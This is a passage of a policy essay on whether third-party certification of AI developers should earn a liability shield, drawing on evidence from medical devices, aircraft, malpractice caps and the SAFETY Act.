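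Decertification is a serious threat only if certifiers look for violations before anyone is hurt. Suppose losing a certificate would cost a developer $30 million in renewed liability and lost business. If the certifier withdrew certificates only after disasters, a required $10 million safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of losing the certificate by one percentage point, which is worth $300,000 to the developer. But if the certifier's audit had an even chance of discovering that the safeguard was missing, leaving it out would cost the developer $15 million on average, so it would spend the $10 million.

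Fathom, the bill's sponsor, writes in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that rules about who is responsible for harm are what give "any oversight regime its teeth", and that tort law already supplies much of this.

### Box-ticking and companies that don't look

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity would produce a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which certified developers had little reason to keep looking for new risks. This was somewhat unfair to the bill. The original SB 813 required certifiers to plan for best practices after a model's release, developers' reports of incidents and newly detected risks, and the correction of violations that appeared after certification. A certifier could have made continuous monitoring a requirement.

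A certifier can verify more easily that monitoring takes place than that it works. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement among experts on which risks matter most. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

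In the health-app case, a certifier might ask the model 1,000 fixed questions about medicines. A developer that wanted only the certificate could train the model just until it answered those questions correctly. If the developer also faced lawsuits, it would have a reason to worry about the questions real patients ask. The box-ticking objection is therefore stronger where tests are poor, as they are for now in a good deal of AI safety, and weaker where a certifier can check something directly, such as whether the company has secured its servers.

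The committee also predicted that deployers would avoid examining certified models "so that they cannot be shown to have intentionally caused resulting harms". Its own self-driving fleet example partly contradicts this, because the fleet company knew of the problems and would still have been immune. If a company keeps its immunity even when it knows about a danger, it has no reason to avoid finding out.

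A deployer with immunity would gain nothing financially by inspecting its system for hazards. Suppose a $500,000 inspection had a one-in-five chance of preventing a death that caused $6 million in losses. The inspection would prevent $1.2 million in expected harm, but the deployer would save none of that in damages.

Deliberate ignorance is a greater risk under a bill like Ohio's, where a developer that never tests its safeguards has fewer known weaknesses to disclose to its certifier. Drafters can deal with this by listing the tests a developer must run and ending its protection if it skips one. The statute should also let a developer keep its protection if it discovers a danger, reports it immediately and fixes it on time, because otherwise developers would create more evidence against themselves the more diligent they were.

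### Competition among certifiers

This assumes that certifiers want to be strict. The developer that expects to pay 80 percent of the harm would save $10 million a year by using a certifier that offered the same shield without requiring the safeguard. A certifier that required it could lose the client, and the committee feared a "race to the bottom".

Others who have studied AI audits share this concern. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organizations that could come to depend on the companies they assess. One commenter in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, part of a federal report, says market incentives probably favor lax audits if they have any effect at all.

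Ball wants developers to choose their certifier because competition should keep audits affordable and encourage certifiers to invent better methods. Competition may well do both, but it is hard to make developers prefer a better audit to an easier one, and the people who would benefit most from a strict audit are strangers who have no say in the choice.

The committee pointed out that Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. Fathom therefore had an interest in how closely the state would supervise certifiers, though that doesn't mean it would be a lenient one. Supervision under the original bill was loose. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, with no threshold for how independent they had to be, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. The amendments that McNerney accepted in April 2025 called for rules on conflicts of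 interest and disclosure of certification revenue.

If only a handful of organizations could qualify, as Fathom estimated, certifiers might compete less at first. But even a single certifier would face some pressure to be lenient, because developers could choose not to get certified.

A legislature can weaken this pressure by separating the certifier's income from the developer's approval. The state could assign certifiers to developers, or collect fees from all developers and pay the certifiers itself. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for independent evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, since an insurer that judges a developer too generously has to pay the claims. A complete shield would remove the insurer's incentive to judge developers carefully, because there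 would be no claims to pay.

### Revoking a lax certifier's license

Ball proposes to prevent a race to the bottom through collective punishment. The government can revoke the license of a certifier it finds negligent, and every developer that certifier approved then loses its protection. In Ball's example, two developers choose the most lenient certifier available, one of them causes a major harm, and the other loses its protection too. Knowing this, both should avoid a certifier known for leniency.

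Whether they would depends on the odds. Suppose five developers each save $10 million a year by using a lax certifier, and each has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing the disaster. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 10 percent. Even if the government always revoked the license afterward, the threat would outweigh the savings only if losing the shield cost each developer more than about $104 million. If the government revoked it half the time, the loss would have to exceed about $208 million.

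Revocation would be a much better deterrent if the government inspected certifiers' work regularly. If inspections had an even chance each year of catching the lax certifier, losing the shield would have to cost a developer only $20 million to deter it from using that certifier. Ball's proposal includes periodic audits of certifiers, and these matter more than the response to a disaster, because a certifier's safety record is a poor guide to its quality when disasters are rare. The lax certifier in this example would have about a 60 percent chance of going five years without one.

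The government might also be unwilling to revoke a certifier's license. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. It would punish developers that had adopted every reasonable safeguard along with those that hadn't, and all of them would probably lobby against it. If one certifier had approved most of the leading developers, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the remaining certifiers might not have the staff to replace it. Officials would also be admitting that they had licensed the wrong organization.

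Developers could anticipate this reluctance. Ball expects the threat of revocation to keep them from crowding into a lenient certifier, but they might be safest with a certifier that everyone uses, because the government would be most reluctant to revoke its license. The original SB 813 didn't resolve the problem. It allowed, but didn't require, the attorney general to revoke a designation when a certified model caused significant harm, and the Senate Judiciary Committee found no specific provision for monitoring certifiers beyond their own audits and annual reports.

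Smaller penalties would be easier to use. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would let a federal center suspend certifiers, revoke their status or "otherwise" discipline them. A state could fine a certifier for a careless audit, or stop it from accepting new clients during an investigation.

Giving the certifier's clients, say, 90 days to find a replacement would also make revocation less indiscriminate. A developer that had bought the $10 million safeguard should pass the new audit, while one that had chosen the lax certifier to avoid buying it would have to buy it then or lose its shield.

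## Checking the predictions against earlier liability shields

If immunity makes companies less careful, injuries should have risen where courts or legislatures have already cut liability. The record is mixed. Hospital patients suffered more preventable injuries after several states capped malpractice damages, but old private planes became less likely to crash after Congress protected their manufacturers. Medical devices and drugs are the closest parallels to AI certification, because their makers gained protection when a product passed a safety review.

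### Medical devices after *Riegel v. Medtronic*

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery as a doctor used it to open a blockage. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which requires evidence that a device is safe and effective. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, and his estate continued the case after he died. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

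The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that FDA approval now blocks claims of strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labeling, to the extent that state law imposes requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which allege that the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. Ohio's AI bill has a similar exception for developers that break a condition of their verification.

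The ruling did reduce lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracked 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. It compared approved devices with high-risk devices that reached the market through FDA clearance, an easier review in which the manufacturer mainly shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance does not give manufacturers *Riegel*'s protection. After 2008, mass litigation over approved devices fell significantly compared with litigation over cleared ones.

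Galasso and Luo examined how companies responded when people sued them, but did not compare injuries before and after *Riegel*. Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation drew fewer reports of deaths and injuries than their earlier devices, and those serious reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies also put more of their patenting into safety during the litigation. If lawsuits push companies toward safer designs, a ruling that prevents lawsuits probably removes some of that pressure. However, Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device. A device that doctors avoided for their sickest patients would also look safer in these data.

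The same study supports part of the case for safe harbors. Companies were about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the affected product category during litigation, which lasted seven years on average. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies were waiting for the case to end, partly because a plaintiff's lawyer may present a redesign as proof that the old design was defective. Companies resumed introducing new products soon after the litigation ended, and there was no decline in their other categories.

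A device company can keep improving its pacemakers while it fights a lawsuit over hip implants. A frontier developer may have one main model that does everything, so a slowdown in "the affected category" could cover most of its business. But a legislature could address the slowdown more narrowly by barring plaintiffs from using a later safety fix as evidence of a defect. Many states already restrict such evidence, and extending the restriction would disadvantage injured people much less than a shield would.

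Manufacturers also seem to have taken more of the risks that *Riegel* shielded from liability. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the decision relative to approvals in low-risk ones. That doesn't show that patients were worse off, since a high-risk heart device may save many more people than it harms. Doctors changed how they used devices too, which Gentry and McMichael think is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. Liability could shift to deployers of certified AI models in the same way.

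### Devices that lost their protection

The most direct evidence on injuries comes from manufacturers that lost a compliance defense. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied lower-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, after the FDA stopped requiring clearance for them in the late 1990s. The change spared manufacturers the review but also meant they could no longer cite FDA clearance as a defense in court.

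Rogers compared 56 of these device types with similar types whose status did not change. Reported hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to the comparison groups. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but that estimate is much less certain because deaths were already rare, at about one every five years for each device type.

The review and the defense ended at the same time, so the drop could have had other causes, such as competition from new companies. Rogers offers two reasons to attribute it to liability. The improvement was concentrated among large manufacturers, which have assets to lose, while small ones can go bankrupt instead of paying. And when the FDA stopped requiring clearance for another group of devices in 2015, after their manufacturers had already lost the compliance defense, safety did not measurably change.

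The size of the effect is open to doubt. The Supreme Court had already held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance generally does not block injury claims, so the defense these manufacturers lost may have been fairly weak by then. The main figures are also counts of reports to the FDA, and companies may report less diligently when a regulator pays them less attention. Rogers replies that the rules on reporting serious injuries are strictly enforced and that reports did not fall after the 2015 change. Rogers could also adjust for the number of procedures for 15 device types, and the decline remained.

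Rogers also studied 12 riskier device types, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from approval to clearance. By Rogers's account, their makers faced an easier review but kept their defense in court, which is roughly what an AI developer would get by switching to a more lenient certifier. Patent filings and applications to sell devices rose by 140 to 315 percent. Serious injuries did not change consistently, although Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalizations rose. With only 12 device types, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in injuries.

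### Michigan's protection for drug makers

From 1996, Michigan gave drug makers immunity from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and its label met FDA requirements, according to *Michigan Drug Maker Immunity* (2023), a note by the law firm Bowman and Brooke. Supporters had argued that lawsuits took money from research, held back newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums. A company lost its immunity if it bribed an FDA official or withheld information that would have led the FDA to reject or withdraw the drug, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*.

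The exception for withholding information was hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that federal law prevented plaintiffs from relying on it unless the FDA had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008), which left the conflict unresolved. An AI statute with an exception for deceiving a certifier should therefore explicitly let a plaintiff prove the deception herself, even if neither the certifier nor the state has found any.

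The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency (2024) reports testimony that the immunity kept Michigan residents and the state's attorneys general out of many national cases over FDA-approved drugs. In 2011, for example, a Michigan appeals court relied on the immunity to reject the state's attempt to recover its Medicaid spending on the painkiller Vioxx.

However, Michigan's injury figures would probably be very weak evidence about drug makers' precautions. A manufacturer sells the same pills with the same label across the country, and Michigan has about 3 percent of the population. Lawsuits from the other 97 percent gave the company nearly the same reason to be careful, and Michigan residents still benefited from that care after giving up their own claims.

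An AI shield in one state would probably work the same way. A developer that sells one model nationwide would not drop a $10 million safeguard because Ohio, with less than 4 percent of Americans, had limited its residents' lawsuits. Injured Ohioans would still lose whatever claims or damages the shield barred. A federal shield, or similar shields in many states, would threaten safety much more, because few plaintiffs elsewhere could still bring the lawsuits that give developers a reason to keep their safeguards.

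The law was also difficult to undo. Legislators introduced at least 19 bills to amend or repeal it between 1999 and 2021, according to Broaddus (2023), a defense lawyer. The repeal finally passed the Senate 30 to 8 and the House 79 to 30. Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office announced the signing on December 7 and said Michigan was joining the 49 states that already allowed such suits (*Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable*, 2023). Bowman and Brooke expected the repeal to cover only claims that arose after it passed, so it would not help people injured by a drug in the previous 27 years.

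### Old aircraft and more careful owners

Annual sales of American private and other small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against their manufacturers multiplied. Planes can fly for decades, so a company could face a claim over a plane it had built in the 1950s. In the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, Congress protected manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old.

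*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used that cutoff to estimate how liability affects accidents. The planes that lost coverage had been built long before, so their makers could no longer change the designs, but owners and pilots could still change how they maintained and flew them. With no manufacturer to sue after a crash, they had more reason to be careful. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, reports that the end of manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent.

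The study provides good evidence that potential victims sometimes take more care when they can't sue. But most of the improvement came from owners flying somewhat less and flying differently. Flying less prevents crashes, but owners also lose the value of the trips they skip. The study can't show whether manufacturers became less careful with new planes, and the act gave them little reason to, since they remained liable for the first 18 years. An equivalent rule for AI would protect hardly any developers, because they replace their models long before the models are 18 years old.

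The act's exceptions fit this reasoning. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people on the ground and medical passengers can still sue the manufacturer of an old plane, and a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly misled the aviation regulator. People on the ground could not have inspected the engine or postponed the flight. Ball's safe harbor for misuse does almost the opposite, since it preserves the claims of many people who chose to use a model and removes the claims of strangers whom a user harmed.

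### Malpractice caps and military doctors

Hospital patients have much less control over their safety than pilots do. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that caps on non-economic damages in malpractice cases were associated with higher rates of preventable injuries in hospitals. The study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability*. It measured safety with federal indicators that count events such as infections after surgery. Relias Media, a trade publisher for hospitals, reports that injuries rose but deaths did not.

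These caps did not limit economic damages, yet care still seems to have worsened. A full shield would remove much more of the incentive to take care. However, five states is a small sample, and the indicators come from billing records, so a change in how hospitals recorded complications could look like a change in safety.

Another study of damage caps found a much smaller effect. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, by Frakes and Jena, used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. It concluded that malpractice liability plays "at most a modest role" in raising the quality of care. One possible reason is that most doctors will follow their profession's customs even when a cap reduces the damages for falling below them.

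The American military offers a test of complete immunity. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) studies a period when active-duty service members could not sue over treatment at a military hospital. Their relatives could sue over their own treatment there, and both groups could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber compared these patients and also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the saving to fewer diagnostic tests.

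The absence of measurable harm doesn't rule out a small increase in rare injuries. The study is also an imperfect guide to how companies would behave, because military doctors don't personally risk paying damages to service members or their spouses. When a service member's wife wins a lawsuit over her care at a base hospital, the federal government pays. An AI developer pays its own damages and would gain directly from immunity.

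Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do too little. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes a companion study in which military doctors with immunity performed about 4 percent more cesarean sections. Gruber's explanation is that a doctor who worries about blame for an unnecessary operation may avoid operating. An AI developer might respond to liability in both ways, by paying for extra tests of little value and by blocking honest users, as Ball fears. Immunity could reduce both kinds of waste, but it would also reduce any useful precautions the developer had been taking because of lawsuits.

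### Tort reform and accidental deaths

The most favorable evidence for cutting liability comes from Rubin and Shepherd, who compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicle accidents, as tort laws changed between 1981 and 2000. They found that the reforms were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths overall. Caps on non-economic damages, limits on product liability and a higher standard of proof for punitive damages were each associated with fewer deaths.

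Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs make safety equipment, medicines and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them, and that people take more care when they expect less compensation. Both explanations are plausible, but state death rates can't show whether either is right. The estimated effect is about 1,200 deaths a year, less than 3 percent of the roughly 45,000 such deaths nationwide in 1990, so other differences between the states that passed reforms and those that didn't could easily distort the result.

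One of the reforms, a relaxation of the collateral source rule, was associated with more deaths. The rule stops a defendant from subtracting from damages what the victim's own insurance has already paid. Relaxing it reduces what defendants owe, much as a damages cap does, so if cheaper safety products explained the main result, this reform should have saved lives too.

The finding on standards of proof gives little support to Ohio's AI bill, because the reforms it covers raised the standard only for punitive damages, while Ohio's bill would also raise it for compensatory damages.

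### Why the results differ

In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a reviewer of an earlier version of Zabinski and Black's paper called previous evidence on whether tort law deters carelessness "maddeningly inconclusive". This is partly because these studies measure different things. They also differ in who could have prevented the injuries and what else gave those people a reason to be careful.

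| Legal change | Who could still prevent injuries | Other reasons for care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices lose FDA clearance and the defense it gave | Manufacturers | Lawsuits, now harder to defeat | 61–71% fewer reported hospitalizations |
| Devices move to an easier review and keep the defense | Manufacturers | FDA clearance | No consistent change; hospitalizations may have risen |
| Makers of aircraft over 18 years old get immunity | Owners, pilots and mechanics | Their own safety | About 13.6% lower chance of an accident |
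| Five states cap malpractice damages | Doctors and hospitals | Remaining liability, licensing and professional custom | More preventable injuries, no rise in deaths |
| Military patients cannot sue | Military doctors | Military supervision and professional custom | 5% less spending, no measurable harm |
| States limit tort claims in general | Companies, doctors and the public | Varied | 24,000 fewer accidental deaths |

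The aircraft result depends heavily on who was in the plane. A pilot understands the danger, controls most of the precautions and may die in a crash. A sedated patient can do nothing about a surgeon's mistake, so when the surgeon has less reason to be careful, nobody else makes up for it. The person in the health-app case was between the two. He could have checked the dose with a pharmacist, but he was using the app because he didn't know the right dose. People also can't respond to a shield by being more careful if they don't know it exists.

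Strict review can do some of what lawsuits do, but the device studies suggest that weak review may not. Rogers cites a survey of mostly young companies in which premarket approval cost $75 million on average and clearance cost $24 million. Experts at the Institute of Medicine considered clearance insufficient to assure safety. That may be why device makers became safer when they had to win in court instead of relying on clearance. Nobody has a comparable before-and-after estimate of injuries for *Riegel*, where the review was much stricter.

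Liability can also make people less safe by driving good products off the market. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and resumed after Congress passed the aviation act, which let some pilots replace old planes with new ones. The seven-year slowdown that Galasso and Luo found could delay safer devices in the same way, although they also found that companies kept doing research while they waited. A safe harbor is more likely to save lives if developers are holding back useful models for fear of lawsuits. Frontier developers have been releasing models every few months despite being sued, so if liability is discouraging anything, it is probably specific uses, such as medical advice, rather than the models themselves.

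### Applying the record to AI

An AI certifier would start with much less experience and power than the FDA. The FDA has regulated medical devices under its present system since 1976, can order recalls, and collects reports of deaths and injuries from manufacturers and hospitals. A private certifier could withdraw a certificate but would have no comparable authority to take a dangerous model off the market. Evidence from *Riegel* or Michigan is therefore a better guide to a shield tied to strong government review than to one tied to a new private audit.

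AI is also a much newer technology. In Rogers's study, easing the review of a device type improved safety only after the type had been in use for a long time, with an estimated break-even point of about 30 years for the riskier devices and 63 years for the others. Before that, manufacturers and doctors were still discovering how the devices could fail. These figures are rough averages for medical products and can't set a timetable for AI. But they suggest that testing before release is especially valuable for a new technology, which supports having certifiers but not replacing lawsuits with certificates while experts are still learning what to test.

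The contrast between large and small device makers seems likely to carry over to AI developers. A leading AI developer could pay for an ordinary death or injury, so lawsuits over such harms should affect its decisions, as they seem to have affected large device makers. Even a large developer behaves like a small one when it faces a disaster that could bankrupt it. Rogers suggests requiring small device companies to carry liability insurance. The same reasoning supports keeping developers liable for ordinary injuries and requiring them to set money aside for larger ones.

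These studies offer almost no guidance about victims of misuse. Patients had chosen, with their doctors, to use the device or have the operation, and most people in a crashed plane had chosen to board it. None of the researchers measured what happened to strangers when a company no longer had to pay for crimes that customers committed with its product. The aviation study's most encouraging finding is unlikely to apply, because the students at Tumbler Ridge could have done little to protect themselves from someone else's use of ChatGPT.

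Catastrophes are even harder to study because they are so rare. Suppose that five developers use the safeguard from the earlier example, which cuts each one's yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that the risks are independent. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 37 percent if all five keep the safeguard and 13 percent if a shield leads them all to drop it. Neither 20 years without a disaster nor a single disaster would therefore prove whether the shield was dangerous.

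Legislators would have to judge a safe harbor mostly by smaller injuries and near misses. Those may be a poor guide to the largest risks, since a developer could test its answers about medicines carefully and still neglect its defenses against bioweapons. But they would at least show whether certified developers had become careless about common harms. The fairest comparison would be between each developer's rate of serious incidents before and after certification. Comparing certified developers with uncertified ones would be misleading if the more careful companies were the first to apply.

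These reports need to be public. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers in about 100 product categories report device problems to an undisclosed database, which accumulated 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but the hidden reports had no such effect. If an AI statute sent incident reports only to certifiers, injured people would have more trouble using whatever rights to sue they still had, and outside researchers could not check whether the safe harbor was making accidents more common.

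## Testing whether developers would accept the bargain

If no developer applies for a certificate under a voluntary safe harbor, injured people keep all their claims and no certifier audits a model. A drafter therefore has to estimate how much liability relief would persuade a developer to pay for an audit, and whether some other reward would work instead.

### The price of joining

A developer that thinks only about money will get certified if doing so saves it more in liability than it costs. Suppose a developer expects injury claims to cost it $40 million a year, including its own legal bills, and certification to cost it $15 million a year in audit fees, staff time and extra safety work.

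| Expected yearly liability | Share the certificate removes | Value to the developer | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 90% | $36 million | Yes |
| $40 million | 25% | $10 million | No |
| $10 million | 90% | $9 million | No |
| $10 million | 25% | $2.5 million | No |

A developer with $40 million of liability would accept an audit in exchange for a strong defense, but not for a weak presumption. A developer with $10 million of liability would refuse any offer, because even complete immunity would save it less than the audit costs. The legislature therefore gets an audit only when it offers the strong defense to the first developer, which is also the case where injured people give up the most.

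A legislature could offer the smallest relief that developers would accept. For the first developer that is 37.5 percent, or $15 million. Some of this could come from lower legal bills instead of lower payments to victims, but probably less than half. In Beider and Elliott's figures for the tort system, defendants spent 14 cents on legal costs for every 65 cents that went to injured people and their lawyers. At that ratio, about $7 million of the developer's $40 million is legal expense. Even if a rule eliminated all of that expense, plaintiffs and their lawyers would still lose $8 million.

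One statute also has to suit many developers. The shield would have to remove 75 percent of a company's expected liability to attract one that expects $20 million. The company that expects $40 million would then save $30 million, twice what it needed to join.

The bargain is worth less to companies that could not pay for a disaster. If the $40 million came from a 2 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion accident, a startup worth $800 million would expect to lose at most $16 million a year. A 90 percent shield would be worth at most $14.4 million a year to it, so it would reject the bargain, even though the threat of lawsuits gives it less reason to be careful than it gives a richer company.

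A state can't remove liability that arises under other states' laws. If claims were spread across states by population, Ohio's law would govern less than 4 percent of the developer's $40 million liability, or about $1.6 million at most. A shield that removed 90 percent of that would be worth about $1.4 million, so on these numbers no frontier developer would buy a $15 million audit for Ohio alone. A California shield could be worth more because many plaintiffs sue developers in the state where the developers have their headquarters. If California's law governed half of the developer's liability, the same shield would be worth $18 million.

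Developers would gain much more if several states accepted the same audit. OpenAI asked for something similar in its letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which was about letting companies satisfy state law by following federal and international frameworks. TechNet complained in 2026 that California, Ohio and Connecticut were each developing their own certification and might demand incompatible practices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

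### Why industry groups opposed near-total protection

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, all opposed the original SB 813 in April 2025. That version would have protected certified developers from nearly every injury suit, so the calculation suggests that AI companies should have liked it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted two industry groups, and neither complained that the shield was too weak. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers, and asked what would count as "significant harm" and what an incident report would have to include. TechNet pointed out that California's air regulator and motor vehicle department already work with established standards bodies. It also feared that "overly academic" standards would reward public disclosures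 and neglect companies' internal testing. Both groups objected that the bill excluded industry from the certifiers. The committee listed Chamber of Progress as an opponent without giving its reasons.

These objections fit the calculation better than they first appear to, because a developer can't count on a certificate whose conditions it doesn't understand. If it thought it had a one-in-three chance of getting and keeping the certificate, a defense worth $36 million would have an expected value of $12 million, less than the cost of applying. A failed application could also hurt the developer in court, since plaintiffs might obtain the certifier's criticisms in discovery.

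Trade groups don't always represent what a frontier developer wants, though. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill in a letter of August 25, 2026, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), which listed OpenAI as a member. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its support for the bill in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Most of the alliance's members sell business software and have little reason to worry about liability for a biological attack.

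By August the bill no longer contained a shield, so the alliance raised different objections. The alliance called state approval of certifiers premature because California had not decided which uses of AI needed an audit, and complained that applicants would not have to show a minimum level of experience. It expected the clause on lawsuits to pressure companies into defensive audits, so it asked for another clause saying that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence.

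If the alliance is right about that pressure, a legislature might not need a shield to attract developers. The table keeps an uncertified developer's liability at its present level, but a jury may think worse of a company that refused an audit after its competitors had passed theirs. Suppose that raised the uncertified developer's expected liability from $40 million to $50 million, while a good audit reduced a certified developer's to $32 million. The certificate would then be worth $18 million, enough to cover its cost, without the statute barring any claims.

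Nobody has measured this effect, and an opponent of the bill had reason to exaggerate it. Under the law as signed, a judge might also exclude evidence that a company never had an audit. Still, this effect is a more plausible reason for companies to get voluntary audits than the weak presumption in the table.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 813, which has no liability shield, in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6. OpenAI had already disowned the safe harbor in Illinois's SB 3444. So neither company made its political support depend on protection from lawsuits. But a company can endorse a voluntary scheme without joining it, and nobody will know how many developers want a California certificate until the state has approved some certifiers.

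### How earlier offers worked

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, makers of security equipment feared that one failed bomb detector could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets a company ask the Department of Homeland Security to approve a product or service. An approved company must carry the insurance that the department specifies, and it owes nothing above that amount for a terrorist attack. A higher level of approval adds a presumption that the company has a complete defense, which plaintiffs can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the company told the department.

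The program started slowly, with its first approvals in June 2004, but hundreds of products and services have since qualified, including security plans for sports stadiums. This is the best evidence that companies will submit to a review in return for liability relief. However, the terms are unusually attractive, because the department charges no application fee and companies can advertise their approval.

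The SAFETY Act's cost to victims is much less clear, because its protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an event an act of terrorism. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, asked federal courts to rule that the act barred the victims' claims because its security contractor held the higher approval, although the secretary had made no such declaration. MGM settled for $800 million before any court decided the question, so even a company that could cite a federal approval could not be sure how much protection it gave.

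Ohio offered businesses a different bargain in its Data Protection Act of 2018. A business sued in tort over a data breach has an affirmative defense if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Nobody certifies the program in advance, so the business has to prove after a breach that it conformed, which may require much the same evidence and experts as proving that it was careful.

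That makes the defense easy to seek but hard to rely on. Businesses don't register for it, so the state has no count of how many improved their security to qualify, and courts have published few decisions applying it. Several other states have passed similar laws, which shows that the idea appeals to legislators but is little evidence of its effect on security.

Medicine provides a clearer test of participation. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties enroll in a program that made compliance with official treatment guidelines a defense to malpractice claims. Most eligible doctors enrolled, but the defense hardly ever came up in court. Enrolling placed very little burden on them, so even a small chance of needing the protection was reason enough to join.

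*Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) reviewed more than 200 malpractice claims from Oregon and concluded that a guideline safe harbor would have changed the legal outcome of very few, and that it might do more good by persuading doctors to follow the guidelines. A guideline protects a doctor only if it covers the disputed treatment and the doctor followed it. An AI certificate limited to the risks that the certifier tested could often give a developer just as little protection.

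Maine's experience suggests that lowering the price of certification can work as well as strengthening the liability shield. If a public fund paid $8 million of the $15 million certification cost, the 25 percent presumption would attract the first developer, which would pay $7 million for $10 million of relief. Injured people would give up at most $10 million a year instead of up to $36 million. Taxpayers would pay the $8 million, or the legislature could collect it from the industry.

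### Paying for audits with contracts, premiums or reputation

In its analysis of the original bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for getting certified. A state can make that reward financial, without taking away any injured person's claim, by buying only certified models. If a developer earned $30 million a year in profit from state contracts and would lose all of it without a certificate, it would pay $15 million for one.

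California already requires companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Requiring an audit would go further and could draw objections about cost. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill on procurement standards for automated decision systems, saying parts of it would delay the state's technology projects and make critical ones more expensive.

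Procurement affects only companies that want to sell to the government, and a small state may not buy enough to interest them. The contract also has to require certification of the same model the public uses. Otherwise, a developer could certify a special version for state agencies and leave the public using one that nobody had audited.

Insurers could also offer discounts for passing audits. If passing one cut a $50 million premium by 30 percent, the developer would save $15 million, the cost of the certificate. This works only while injured people can still sue, because an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to offer the discount. For now, such discounts may suit deployers better than frontier developers, which may not be able to buy enough coverage.

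Some developers accept outside scrutiny without any of these rewards. Anthropic, for example, gives outside evaluators from the nonprofit METR much the same access as its employees. This is good evidence that liability relief isn't always necessary, but weaker evidence about other developers, because those with the most to hide are the least likely to invite an evaluator in. A company can also usually end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

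### Requiring the audit

The three consumer and public-interest groups that opposed the original SB 813 thought legislators should simply regulate AI developers. If the law requires developers to be audited, legislators do not need to shield them from injured people's claims as an incentive.

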